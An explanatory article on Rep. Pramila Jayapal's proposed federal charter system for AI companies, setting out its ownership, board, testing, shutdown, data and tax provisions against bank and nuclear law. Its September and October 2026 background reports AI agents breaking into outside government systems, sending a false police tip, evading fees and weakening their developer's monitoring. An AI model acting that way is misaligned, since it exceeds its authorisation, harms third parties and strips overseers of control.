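# Rep. Pramila Jayapal's proposal for federal charters for AI companies

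## Bank charters and the state of American AI law in autumn 2026

The National AI Charter Act framework is a policy outline that Rep. Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Seattle, released on 1 October 2026. It would require every AI company doing business in the United States to hold a federal charter, which is a government grant that lets a company carry on a given business under certain conditions and that the government can revoke. According to Jayapal's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026), the framework is modelled partly on the national bank charter and partly on the federal testing of nuclear materials and dangerous weapons before their release. Jayapal calls it a "bill" in that announcement, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) makes clear that nobody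 has introduced it in Congress. She sits on the House Judiciary Committee, which handles antitrust law, and is a former chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, the organised left wing of the House Democrats.

Jayapal's district covers most of Seattle and is home to Amazon's headquarters. Amazon rents out computing power that other companies use to run AI, offers AI models through a service called Bedrock and develops its own Nova models. The framework would not let one company do all of this. Jayapal founded the immigrant advocacy group OneAmerica and served in the Washington state Senate before she won her seat in Congress in 2016. In 2021, before the AI boom, she introduced the Ending Platform Monopolies Act, a bipartisan bill to stop dominant online platforms from owning businesses that create conflicts of interest. The Judiciary Committee approved it, but it never became law. She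 now co-chairs the Monopoly Busters Caucus, and she signed as co-chair her article defending the framework, The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026).

### How a national bank gets its charter

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury Department, charters national banks and then supervises them. The OCC's *Comptroller's Licensing Manual* (2021) sets out the chartering procedure. The founders normally meet OCC staff first. They then submit a business plan covering at least three years, with financial projections and a fallback strategy. The OCC takes fingerprints and financial histories from the proposed directors, executives and main shareholders. The founders publish a notice in a local newspaper, and the public has 30 days to comment. OCC examiners interview the people involved and check whether the projections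 are realistic for the market. The agency aims to decide within 120 days of receiving a complete application.

The OCC considers whether a proposed bank's founders know banking law, whether its managers and directors have experience with the products they plan to sell, and whether the bank has enough capital for its plans, can become and stay profitable, and will operate in a "safe and sound" manner, the standard term in bank law for prudent practice. A bank that will lend to the public must also show how it will meet the credit needs of its community, including poorer neighbourhoods.

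The OCC applied these tests on 4 August 2026, when it turned down bunq, a Dutch online bank that wanted to open a national bank in New York. The founders proposed to start with $50 million, first from the owner's personal holdings and then from a dividend paid by the Dutch bank. They later raised the figure to $58.3 million without saying where the extra money would come from. The main lending product was to be unsecured credit cards, with which none of the proposed managers or directors had experience. The proposed chief executive planned to work part-time and spend most of the year abroad. *Corporate Decision #1384* (2026) found that the application failed on capital, management, profitability, safe operation and knowledge of the law. It also rejected bunq's estimate of future loan losses as not credible, because the estimate was lower than at other credit card banks under OCC supervision.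 A new regulator of AI companies would at first have no comparable cases for making such judgments.

Bunq may appeal to the OCC's ombudsman or apply again. The OCC can return an incomplete application without ruling on it, and it announced in *Filing Decision Process* (2026) that it would publish every denial.

The OCC approves a charter in two steps. Preliminary approval lets the founders hire staff and raise capital, which they must do within 12 months. The bank must open within 18 months, and examiners visit shortly before it does. The OCC issues the charter only with final approval. A bank that wants insured deposits also needs separate approval from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC).

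A bank's capital is the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors or the insurance fund do. A new national bank must normally keep core capital of at least 8 percent of its assets for its first three years. During that time it also needs the OCC's written non-objection before it departs significantly from its business plan, hires an executive officer or changes its board. Some charters also limit the bank to a narrow business. In February 2026, the OCC gave preliminary approval to a bank on condition that it hold minimum capital and liquidity and restrict itself to trust company operations and related activities (Orrick, *OCC conditionally approves national trust charter for digital assets-focused bank*, 2026).

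### Supervision, and how a bank loses its charter

Once a bank is open, examiners rate it from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and exposure to market swings. A new bank gets at least quarterly reviews, an on-site visit within six months and a full examination within the first year. An established bank has a full on-site examination every 12 or 18 months, with off-site monitoring in between. The "round-the-clock federal oversight" that Jayapal's announcement attributes to bank charters therefore overstates how closely a small bank is supervised.

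Oversight has also become lighter. A 2026 law raised the asset limit for well-run banks to qualify for the 18-month examination cycle from $3 billion to $6 billion, and the Federal Reserve and the other bank regulators jointly put the change into effect (*Agencies reduce regulatory burden for community banks*, 2026). Since January 2026 the OCC has dropped examination work that no statute or regulation requires at community banks (*Examinations*, 2025), a category that now includes banks with up to $30 billion in assets. Despite the bunq refusal, the agency under the Trump administration has also been approving new charters "at a pace not seen in recent history", according to Simpson Thacher's *OCC Signals Heightened Focus on De Novo Charter Application Quality* (2026). How strictly the government uses its power to inspect banks and refuse charters depends a good deal on who runs the agency,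 and the same would be true of an AI regulator built on this pattern.

When examiners find a problem, they usually start by demanding in writing that the board correct it. The OCC can back up that demand with its powers under section 1818 of title 12 of the US Code, which allows it to order a bank to stop a practice, fine the bank, and remove individual officers or ban them from banking. It can enforce the conditions it wrote into the charter approval in the same way.

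The most severe step is receivership, in which an outsider takes control of the bank, sells its assets and pays its creditors. Under the statute reproduced in OpenJurist's *12 USC 191*, the Comptroller may appoint a receiver without prior notice or a hearing on grounds that include insolvency, concealment of records and wilful violation of a final cease-and-desist order. For an insured bank, the receiver is the FDIC. The bank has 30 days to challenge the appointment in court, but by then it has already lost control of its business. Forfeiture of the charter as a punishment is slower, because section 93 of the same title requires the Comptroller to sue and a federal court to find that the directors knowingly broke the national banking law or let others break it. Most national bank charters end through a merger, a conversion to a state charter or an ordinary failure.

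### Charter, licence and certificate of incorporation

Founders generally create a company in the United States by filing a certificate of incorporation with a state and paying a fee. Delaware, where many large companies incorporate, allows a corporation for any lawful business. State officials do not assess the founders' competence or the business plan, and they do not inspect the company. The certificate makes the company a separate legal entity, so it can own property, sign contracts and be sued, and its shareholders are not liable for its debts.

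An ordinary business licence, unlike a charter, permits an existing company or person to carry on one regulated activity, such as serving alcohol or running a pharmacy. The licensing office checks what is relevant to that activity and seldom considers who sits on the board or what other businesses the owner has.

A national bank charter both creates a company and permits it to operate. Once the founders have signed the organization certificate and articles of association and filed them with the OCC, the bank exists as a legal entity under federal law, without any state certificate. It may not do any banking until the OCC grants final approval. The OCC's *Evaluating Charter Applications From Financial Technology Companies* acknowledges that the agency's documents often refer to chartering as "licensing". The word fits the permission to operate, but a charter's conditions reach further into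 the company than an ordinary license's do, covering its owners, directors, capital and lines of business.

Jayapal describes the AI charter as a requirement for doing business in the country, which makes it first a licence. It can be called a charter because it is also meant to regulate a company's internal affairs as extensively as bank law regulates a bank's.

### The law on AI companies when the framework appeared

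There was nothing comparable for AI. On 1 October 2026 no federal agency licensed AI companies in general, and a developer could train a powerful model and sell it without federal permission. The closest equivalent was a June 2026 executive order in which President Trump called on developers to submit frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, for a 30-day review. Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written by two members of Congress, pointed out that participation was voluntary. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reported in mid-September that members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills.

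The binding rules written for frontier developers came from three states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, which the statute defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and protect whistleblowers.

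New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), it will require large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026 and which also takes effect at the start of 2027. IAPP's *A View from DC* groups it with the other two as a transparency law. SB 315 goes further than its models in one respect, by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) identifies it as the first state law to do so.

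These laws require a company to disclose what it is doing and, in Illinois, to let auditors check. The central feature of a charter is that a company must wait for a regulator's approval before it releases a model, and these laws do not require that. Their main duties also apply only to a handful of very large developers, whereas Jayapal wants a charter for every AI company. Her framework would leave state laws in place and add the federal requirement.

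### September 2026

The framework came out at the end of a month in which AI safety became a national political issue. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, publicly resigned from Anthropic. He wrote in a post that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The post went viral (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The next day Anthropic disclosed that one of its Claude models had reached real outside systems during a cybersecurity test, the fourth such incident it had reported.

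Anthropic, Google and OpenAI then made more disclosures. Their AI agents, which carry out multi-step computer tasks on their own, had probed or broken into outside systems without authorisation, including US and Australian government websites in OpenAI's case. The New York Times reported on 29 September that OpenAI staff had warned that the company supervised its model tests poorly, and that executives had dismissed the warnings to avoid delaying releases.

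Some of the companies offered to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking AI developers to increase their models' capabilities more slowly, and he promised outside evaluators access from within the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the same day that he agreed and would match the commitment. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay but announced no similar commitments. OpenAI went further by pausing training of its most capable models on 25 September. Three days later, it announced that it would not release its newest one, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns.

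No law required any of this, and antitrust law may even have been an obstacle. Four paying customers of the companies' chatbots filed a proposed class action alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI had broken antitrust law by coordinating the slowdown. Whatever the suit's merits, competitors who agree to slow down risk this kind of claim. A limit set by Congress would not depend on such an agreement.

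Congress set no binding safety rules for AI companies in September. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, and the White House settled on a voluntary accord with the leading companies, which was signed on 29 September. Jayapal released her framework two days later.

On 2 October OpenAI disclosed another hack of an Australian government website. A week later Anthropic revealed that its agents had tried to apply for visas on a State Department website, sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police and evaded a fee for public voter data on a Georgia state website. On 20 October OpenAI reported that agents doing internal coding work had taken steps to weaken its monitoring systems. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) collects these cases. They were disclosed too late to have prompted the framework, but they bear on the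 argument for it.

The federal response in October relied on existing powers. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on the security incidents, their safeguards and their marketing, and later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in the training and testing of AI agents.

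## What the framework would require

Under Jayapal's framework, an AI company could operate only with a federal charter, whereas the subpoenas and voluntary practices of October left every company free to keep operating. The charter's conditions would cover a company's owners, board, workforce and training data, as well as the safety of its models.

In September Jayapal hosted a hearing on Big Tech and surveillance AI. The speakers included an AI policy researcher, a former Meta employee and a founder of the group Amazon Employees for Climate Justice. She released the framework on 1 October and defended it in an opinion article on 10 October. Three days later she discussed it on the podcast Organized Money. *Charting a New Course on AI Regulation* (Dayen, 2026), by the podcast's co-host, calls corporate charters an "old but reliable method" of regulating companies. Broadband Breakfast, a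 trade publication, described the provisions in detail on 28 November. Its chief executive, Drew Clark, interviewed Jayapal on 1 December at a Washington conference about AI and broadband policy in the next Congress.

At the end of November, the framework was still an outline and had not been introduced as a bill. Many of its provisions state an aim but not a procedure, which a bill would have to add.

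### Who would grant a charter

According to Broadband Breakfast, Congress would decide whether to charter any AI company valued at $1 billion or more. Smaller companies would apply to a new federal body, the National AI Charter Authority, which would also oversee compliance and manage federal testing of AI systems.

Jayapal would have Congress charter large AI companies individually, as it once did with banks. Congress created the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and the Second in 1816, each with a 20-year charter. It let the first charter lapse, and President Andrew Jackson vetoed a renewal of the second. Since 1863, Congress has left the approval of national banks to the Comptroller of the Currency.

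The $1 billion threshold would cover many companies besides the frontier developers. Investors often value a fast-growing software company at many times its revenue. At 20 times revenue, a start-up with $50 million in sales is worth $1 billion. It would need Congress's approval even though its revenue is far below the thresholds in California and New York. Valuations can also be hard to determine, because a listed company's value changes daily and a private company's may change only when it raises money. A bill would have to set a date for measuring value and include rules for companies that cross the threshold during their charter.

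Every charter would need reapproval after ten years, so a company could lose its charter if the government did nothing. A national bank's charter, by contrast, has no expiry date and lasts until the government acts to end it. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on federal agencies, an agency licence stays in force while the agency considers a timely application for renewal. The Act counts charters as licences, so this rule would protect a small company waiting for the Charter Authority, but not a large company waiting for Congress, which is not an agency. Unless the bill provided otherwise, a large company could lose its right to operate because Congress was too busy to consider its renewal in time.

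Charter fees would pay for the Charter Authority, much as fees from banks pay for the OCC. The Authority would therefore depend on chartered companies, not Congress, for its yearly budget. A bipartisan council of state attorneys general would advise it. State attorneys general enforce state consumer law and, in California and New York, the new laws on frontier developers.

### What a chartered company could own

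The main ownership rule would let a company own AI infrastructure (the chips, data centers and cloud services on which AI runs) or AI systems, but not both, a restriction known as structural separation. Jayapal argues that chip and cloud companies could otherwise control the models that depend on them. *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (Saxena, 2026) compares the rule to the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which separated commercial from investment banking. Jayapal confirmed in the December interview that Amazon Web Services would have to choose between the two and divest one.

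A chartered AI company also could not take part in search or social media, or own businesses in sectors that include retail, banking and pharmaceuticals. These limits address a different concern from the infrastructure rule, which deals with cloud companies that can favour their own models over those of rivals that rent their servers. A search engine or social network that owns a model can put it in front of billions of users and train it on what they do. Jayapal wants to keep AI from being "baked into the core Internet platforms everyone uses", according to her announcement.

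Because companies can also gain influence over each other without a merger, the framework would prohibit interlocking executive boards, where the same people help run two companies, as well as cross-equity stakes and exclusive bundling deals. In its narrow sense, "cross-equity" means that two companies hold shares in each other. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic are mostly one-way, so if the ban covered only mutual holdings, it would miss the most important financial ties between cloud companies and AI developers.

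A company that used its market dominance to suppress competitors or lock in users could also face a separation order. Unlike the other ownership rules, this one depends on the company's conduct, which someone would have to establish. Under current antitrust law, the government must prove a violation in court before a judge can break up a company. A bill would have to specify whether the Charter Authority could order a separation on its own.

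### Directors, safety officers and unions

Each company would have to give board seats to a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. Broadband Breakfast describes one seat for each. On a board of eleven, the other eight directors could outvote these three, who would gain access to information and a chance to object, but little control. The effect would also depend on who fills the seats, since a company that could pick its own public-interest advocate would have good reason to choose an agreeable one.

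The company would also need an independent chief safety officer who reports to the board. This officer would work inside the company every day, which directors seldom do, and could raise concerns with the board without going through the chief executive. When OpenAI executives reportedly dismissed staff warnings about model tests, such an officer could have taken those warnings to the directors.

Executives would sign quarterly certifications of safety and compliance under penalty of perjury. Federal perjury carries up to five years in prison, but only for wilfully stating something material that one does not believe to be true. An executive who honestly but wrongly certified a model as safe would not have committed perjury.

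The company itself would have a legal duty to identify and prevent systemic risks and public harm. Read literally, a duty to prevent harm is stricter than the usual duty to take reasonable care. A carmaker that designs and tests its brakes properly has taken reasonable care even if a car later crashes. A company with an absolute duty to prevent harm would be in breach after any serious accident, however careful it had been.

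The framework would require companies to recognise unions and bargain with their workers. The National Labor Relations Act already requires an employer to bargain once a majority of a group of workers has properly chosen a union. The federal labour board can order an employer to bargain but cannot fine it for refusing. If recognition were a charter condition, a company that refused it could lose its right to operate. The bill would have to specify whether a company must recognise a union before a majority has chosen it, and who takes the union seat on the company's board if there is no union.

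Jayapal's announcement also contains a general ban on "exploiting workers". One practice she seems to have in mind is companies telling workers to train the AI models that will replace them, which she objects to in her article in The Capitol Forum. Banning this practice would go well beyond collective bargaining, because it would limit what an employer may ask of staff even where no union exists.

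### Testing, banned uses and emergency shutdown

Before releasing a high-risk AI system, a company would have to demonstrate its safety in an isolated government testing facility and obtain federal approval. Isolation matters because AI agents reached real outside systems during company tests in 2026. The requirement would shift the burden of proof to the company, whereas today a regulator generally has to show that a product broke the law. Government officials and certified nonprofits could keep testing a system after its release, when customers may have connected it to tools and data that the first test did not include.

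A developer can use a model internally for months without selling it, and a rule that requires testing and approval only before release would not cover that use. The OpenAI agents that weakened the company's monitoring systems, for example, were doing internal coding work. The general duty to prevent harm might cover such use.

Jayapal's article lists the uses and capabilities that the charter would ban or restrict:

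- models that could escape human control, help build weapons of mass destruction or facilitate crime;
- chatbots that make children emotionally dependent, promote eating disorders or enable suicidal thoughts;
- deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of people;
- AI surveillance pricing, in which a seller uses personal data to decide what to charge each customer;
- the use of AI to deny or delay health care, housing or public benefits.

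The list mixes what a model can do with how customers use it. A developer can test whether its model gives useful instructions for making a pathogen, but it may have no way of knowing that an insurer is using the model to deny claims. If only the developer holds a charter, the government can punish only the developer for the insurer's decision. Requiring the insurer to hold one too would make the system far larger.

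The ban on facilitating crime needs a threshold. A model that writes a good business letter can also write a fraudulent one, so a literal ban would cover every capable chatbot. A workable rule would have to depend on how much a model adds to what a criminal could do without it, and on how serious the crime is.

Companies would also have to maintain an emergency shutdown capability, which federal safety inspectors could trigger by direct order. For a model that runs only on servers the company controls, this could mean cutting off all users at once. A company has no central way to shut down an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

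### Personal data, copyrighted works and likenesses

AI companies could not use copyrighted works, trade secrets or personal likenesses without authorisation. The copyright rule would change the most, because AI developers have trained models on vast numbers of books, articles and images without asking the owners. They have defended this as fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal judge accepted that defence for training on books, but not for the library of pirated copies that Anthropic had kept. Under Jayapal's rule, the company would need permission before training, and training without it would endanger the charter even where a court might have found fair use.

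The rule would matter less for trade secrets, since taking them is already illegal. It would add a federal condition on the use of a person's likeness, meaning their face or voice, which state law mostly governs.

A bill would have to define authorisation. A publisher may own the rights to a novel whose author objects to AI training, and either could claim the right to decide. A photograph may involve both the photographer's copyright and the face of the person in it. Billions of web pages have no owner a developer could easily find. Some countries let owners opt out of AI training, which requires the owner to act. Jayapal's wording suggests the opposite, that developers could not use material without permission.

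The charter would ban "predatory commercial surveillance" and bar companies from training AI on data they harvested by tracking people online. Jayapal's article lists locations, searches, connections with family and friends, shopping habits and interests as the kinds of data she means. The ownership rules support these limits, because an AI company that cannot own a search engine or a social network has less tracking data of its own. It could still buy such data from brokers unless the ban covered purchases too.

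Most people have clicked "agree" on terms that permit tracking, and if that counts as consent, the ban would change little. The ban would also be difficult to apply to models that companies trained before the law took effect. A developer cannot simply delete one person's data from a finished model, and retraining a frontier model from scratch is very expensive. The Federal Trade Commission set a strict precedent in 2021, when it required Everalbum, a photo storage app, to delete facial recognition models that it had developed with its users' photos. But Everalbum was a small company, and nobody has applied such an order to a model with hundreds of millions of users.

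### The Monopoly Data Tax and AI bonds

The framework would also tax the money that large technology companies made from personal data. Jayapal calls this the Monopoly Data Tax, and the proceeds would fund direct payments to all Americans. Her article gives no rate, formula or payment amount. She describes the tax as a return of wealth owed to the public, which suggests that she wants to tax at least some past gains.

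Who pays would depend on what is taxed. In *34 Ways to Tax AI*, a Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator paper, Ramzanali (2026) separates a general data tax from taxes on surveillance data and on data brokers, and identifies AI model makers, platforms and brokers as the possible payers. He also lists taxes on surveillance advertising and windfall profits, either of which could serve Jayapal's purpose.

Ramzanali points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are unprofitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia make large profits. A tax on profits from personal data would therefore fall on the established platforms but not the AI start-ups, while a tax on the amount of data a company holds or uses would reach both. Jayapal writes of clawing back "Big Tech's ill-gotten gains", which better fits a tax on the platforms.

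The United States has about 340 million people, so paying each of them $100 would cost $34 billion. According to Ramzanali, the five profitable companies received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. A tax that raised the same amount would fund payments of about $220 a person, before administrative costs.

If the surveillance ban worked, companies would stop earning money from tracking, so a tax on that income would soon raise little. A tax on past gains would avoid this problem, but the government could take those gains only once, so the tax could more easily fund one payment or several instalments than a permanent yearly income.

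Broadband Breakfast also lists "AI bonds" alongside the provisions on data and workers, but Jayapal's article does not mention them. The term could refer to either of two instruments. One is a surety bond, which a company provides before it starts work to guarantee that money is available if it causes damage. Federal law requires coal companies to post such bonds before they mine, to pay for restoring the land. A surety bond for AI would protect people whom the technology harms. The other is a financial bond, a debt that pays interest to its holder, which could raise money or share the industry's earnings. The amount matters as much as the type, because a small developer might be unable to afford a surety bond large enough to cover a catastrophe.

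### Penalties and the laws that would stay in force

A company that refuses the charter's terms, breaks them or endangers the public would have to shut down. Executives could face criminal consequences for reckless or repeated offences. In criminal law, recklessness usually means knowing of a serious risk and ignoring it, so prosecutors would not have to prove that an executive meant to cause harm. Jayapal's article does not specify the crimes or sentences.

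Jayapal says fines neither repair the damage nor really deter companies, so she promises "serious, mandatory consequences" for charter violations instead. Bank regulators, by contrast, usually start with a written demand. If every violation led to closure, the Charter Authority would have to treat a late certification like the release of a dangerous model. It might then avoid finding violations at all. A bill would need to reserve closure for certain offences and set lesser penalties for the rest.

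The charter would not displace, or preempt, existing federal, state or local law. Police, prosecutors and regulators could still enforce those laws against AI companies and their executives. California's SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws would continue to apply, so a large developer could have to report the same incident to several states and the Charter Authority.

Jayapal also wants the framework to confirm how existing laws apply to AI, so that judges don't have to decide this case by case. Courts have had to consider, for example, whether a chatbot is a "product" under the law that makes manufacturers liable for defects. A clear answer in a federal statute would help people who sue AI companies. Breaking these laws would also violate the company's charter, so a company that broke a consumer protection law could have to pay damages and also risk losing its right to operate.

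Jayapal departs from her banking model on preemption. A national bank accepts federal supervision and in return is exempt from state laws that would significantly interfere with its powers. It can also borrow from the Federal Reserve and offer insured deposits. An AI company would take on similar and in some respects heavier obligations, but would receive only permission to operate.

### How closely the provisions follow their models

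The table sets the main provisions beside their closest equivalents in the bank, nuclear and weapons rules that Jayapal's announcement names as models.

| Provision | Closest existing rule | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Congress charters companies worth $1 billion or more | Congress's charters for the First and Second Banks of the United States | Covers all the large companies in an industry |
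| The Charter Authority charters smaller companies | OCC approval of national banks | The charter expires after ten years |
| Fees fund the regulator | OCC fees on national banks | Little difference |
| Companies choose between AI infrastructure and AI systems | Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 | Separates suppliers from their customers |
| No ownership of retail, banking or drug businesses | Bank Holding Company Act of 1956, which keeps owners of banks out of most commercial businesses | Adds search and social media |
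| Reserved board seats | None: the OCC vets the directors of new banks but reserves no seats for unions or the public | New requirement |
| Independent chief safety officer | Chief risk officers at large bank holding companies | Applies to small companies too |
| Quarterly certifications under penalty of perjury | Quarterly financial reports that bank officers and directors sign | Covers the safety of AI systems |
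| Federal testing and approval before release | Nuclear licensing and military weapons testing | The government tests commercial products in its own facilities |
| Shutdown on an inspector's order | Nuclear Regulatory Commission orders to stop a reactor | An inspector can give the order directly |

The comparison with nuclear materials and weapons is looser than Jayapal suggests. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission bases its licensing decisions mainly on evidence that applicants supply. The Defense Department tests major weapons before full production, but as the buyer. Jayapal's proposal goes further than either model by having the government test privately developed products in its own facilities before their makers could sell them to the public.

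The Monopoly Data Tax, the payments to the public, and the rules on copyright, likenesses and personal data have no real counterpart in bank, nuclear or weapons regulation. They come from separate debates about privacy, creative work and the distribution of wealth, and Congress could enact any of them without a charter system.

### "AI company" and other undefined terms

Broadband Breakfast reports that the framework does not define "AI company". The rest of the framework depends on that term. OpenAI is plainly an AI company, but the term may also cover a start-up that sells a legal research tool built on OpenAI's model, or a hospital that adapts an open-weight model to read scans.

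A broad definition could count the many banks that train their own fraud-detection models as AI companies, and the rule against owning a banking business would then forbid them to be banks. Retailers that forecast demand with AI and drug companies that use it to design molecules would have the same problem. The definition must therefore separate companies that make AI from those that use it, which is difficult when a user can modify a model and then sell access to the result. California avoids much of this by counting computing operations, but a threshold as high as California's would exempt most of the companies that Jayapal wants to charter.

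A similar question arises with foreign developers. A Chinese company that sells access to its model in the United States does business there and would presumably need a charter. If it only publishes an open-weight model, and an American cloud company offers that model to customers, the cloud company might need the charter instead. But the cloud company could not hold one, because it already owns infrastructure.

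The framework also does not specify how its restrictions would apply to different corporate structures. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, which owns a search engine, a cloud business and the Gemini models. The charter requirement could apply to the AI unit alone or to the whole group. If Alphabet spun off the unit and gave its shares to Alphabet's shareholders, the same people would at first own both companies. A bill would have to define whether that counts as separation.

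"AI infrastructure" is also hard to define. A rule against owning it could cover a developer that builds a data center only to train its own models. OpenAI and Anthropic have both announced data center projects, so a strict reading would affect them, though Jayapal does not usually count them among the Big Tech monopolies. A narrower rule could apply only to companies that rent computing power to others.

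The definition of "high-risk" would determine how many systems need federal approval. The European Union's AI Act classifies many systems by use, so software for screening job applicants can be high-risk even if it is technically simple. American state laws on frontier developers classify models mainly by the computing power used to train them. Jayapal's list of banned uses includes both catastrophic capabilities and everyday decisions about housing and benefits, so drafters would have reason to follow either approach. The European approach would send far more systems to the government's testing facilities.

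Finally, a bill would need a timetable. AI companies already serve more than a billion people, and a law that took effect at once would make them all unlawful until they received charters. Congress could give existing companies temporary charters or a few years to apply. It would have to decide whether they could release new models in the meantime, and how soon they must sell any businesses that a chartered company may not own.

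## The case for charters, as Jayapal and her allies make it

Jayapal argues that AI harms have common causes in concentrated markets, surveillance and the pursuit of profit, and that laws dealing with them one at a time let lobbyists divide the victims. She also argues that fines imposed after the harm neither repair the damage nor deter the next offence. She concludes that the government should let a company operate only if it meets every condition in a single charter from the start. Other Democrats and advocacy groups made parts of this argument before the framework appeared, but usually about narrower measures, so their statements are not endorsements of the charter.

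### The September hearing and the root of the harms

Two weeks before she released the framework, Jayapal hosted her hearing on Big Tech and surveillance AI. Her office described the theme as AI policy at a time when "Big Tech monopolists aim to take over the industry", in a release that Targeted News Service carried on 17 September. Democrats were in the minority in the House, so she could not call an official committee hearing or compel anyone to testify.

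Two of the speakers, the former Meta employee and the co-founder of the Amazon workers' group, came from the technology workforce, which Jayapal presents as an ally. In an interview for KIRO 7's *Rep. Jayapal on Tariffs, AI, Bite of Seattle Response* (2026), she said that 60 percent of her constituents work for "these companies" and want regulation too. That figure cannot be right, because 60 percent of a House district's roughly 760,000 residents would be far more people than Amazon and Microsoft employ in all of Washington state.

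The testimony Jayapal uses most came from a mother named Leila, whose son Sam died at 19. Jayapal opens and closes her article in The Capitol Forum with his story. She writes that Sam asked ChatGPT how to use drugs responsibly and came to treat it as his best friend, that it gave him false and dangerous medical information, and that it did not alert the authorities when he told it he was having trouble breathing. Jayapal says Leila is one of hundreds of parents who have lost children while AI companies put profit first, but she gives no source for that number.

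She traces Sam's death and the other harms on her list to the way AI companies earn money. A chatbot that keeps people talking brings in more revenue and data, so companies put engagement ahead of safety. The same motive leads them to track shoppers, copy creative work without paying and release AI agents before they can control them. If she is right, a law on children's chatbots alone would leave the incentive in place to cause other harms.

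Sam's case supports some parts of the framework better than others. Safety testing before release and the general duty to prevent harm might have helped him. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, did not grow out of a search engine or a social network, and separating Google from its Gemini models would not have changed what ChatGPT told him. The specific chatbot bans in Jayapal's article do not plainly cover his case either, since none mentions advice about drugs.

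The evidence on market structure comes mainly from the cost of building AI. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry's concentrated power, told the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026 that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had spent $130.65 billion on data centers in the first quarter, 71 percent more than a year earlier. She said they expected to spend about $700 billion over the whole year, and cited a Morgan Stanley projection that the big technology companies will spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 but generate only half of that in cash (West, 2026). Few start-ups can build on this scale, so most must rent from the companies that can, and those companies need AI to earn a great deal of money soon.

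These figures show concentration and commercial pressure, but not that either causes all the harms on Jayapal's list. Profit explains surveillance pricing and addictive chatbots well, but it is a weaker explanation for AI agents that break into outside systems, because developers do not yet know how to make agents reliably stay within their instructions. A university or government laboratory using the same training methods could have the same problem, even under less pressure to release its agents.

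Jayapal also objects that a few companies dominate AI, and she says they are locked in a "race to the bottom". But breaking up the dominant companies could bring in more competitors and speed up the race. Her best reply is that a charter would set the same minimum for every competitor, so no company could gain by going below it. That reply depends on the safety conditions and would work with any number of developers.

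### Why she distrusts single-issue bills

In her announcement, Jayapal says lobbyists benefit when Congress treats privacy, children's safety, workers' rights and competition as separate subjects. She says they split a broad coalition into small groups, stall each group's bill and argue for self-regulation in the meantime. In 2021, she had called self-regulation by Big Tech "patently ineffective".

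The Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act gave Jayapal a recent example. She voted against it in June 2026 because its safeguards were too weak, according to *Jayapal Statement on Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act NO Vote* (2026). The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for stricter regulation of large technology companies, says the industry wrote the bill. Its *44 AGs Oppose the House's Industry-Written KIDS Act* also puts Big Tech's spending on lobbying California lawmakers at $12 million in a single year. At the rate West reported, four companies spend that much on data centers every 12 minutes, so even a slim chance of weakening a costly bill is worth the money to them.

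A May 2026 letter is also evidence that the coalition Jayapal wants to hold together exists. In it, the Tech Oversight Project (2026) joined the American Federation of Teachers, the American Association of People with Disabilities and other groups in opposing any federal AI bill that preempts state law. They offered to work on a federal baseline that leaves state laws in place, as Jayapal's framework does. But the groups united on the single issue of preemption and did not need to agree on who may own a cloud company.

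A comprehensive bill can also unite its opponents. Chip makers, cloud companies, social networks, AI start-ups and banks that build their own models would all have reasons to fight the charter, though many would ignore a bill on chatbots for children. The record in Congress also favours narrow bills. A broad privacy bill, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, passed a House committee by 53 votes to 2 in 2022 but never reached the floor. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which deals only with intimate images published without the subject's consent, including deepfakes. Jayapal can answer that narrow bills pass because they threaten little of the companies' business.

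Jayapal still supports narrower bills. In December 2025 she was one of three members who co-led the AI Civil Rights Act in the House with its sponsor, Yvette Clarke. Rep. Jayapal's office (2025) described it as a bill to stop companies from using biased algorithms in critical decisions about people's lives, with testing before and after deployment.

### Why she says fines come too late

Jayapal argues that fines neither repair the damage nor deter companies. Fines plainly cannot repair the damage when people have died, or when a catastrophe is larger than the company responsible could pay for. Whether they deter companies depends on the size of the fine and the chance of having to pay it.

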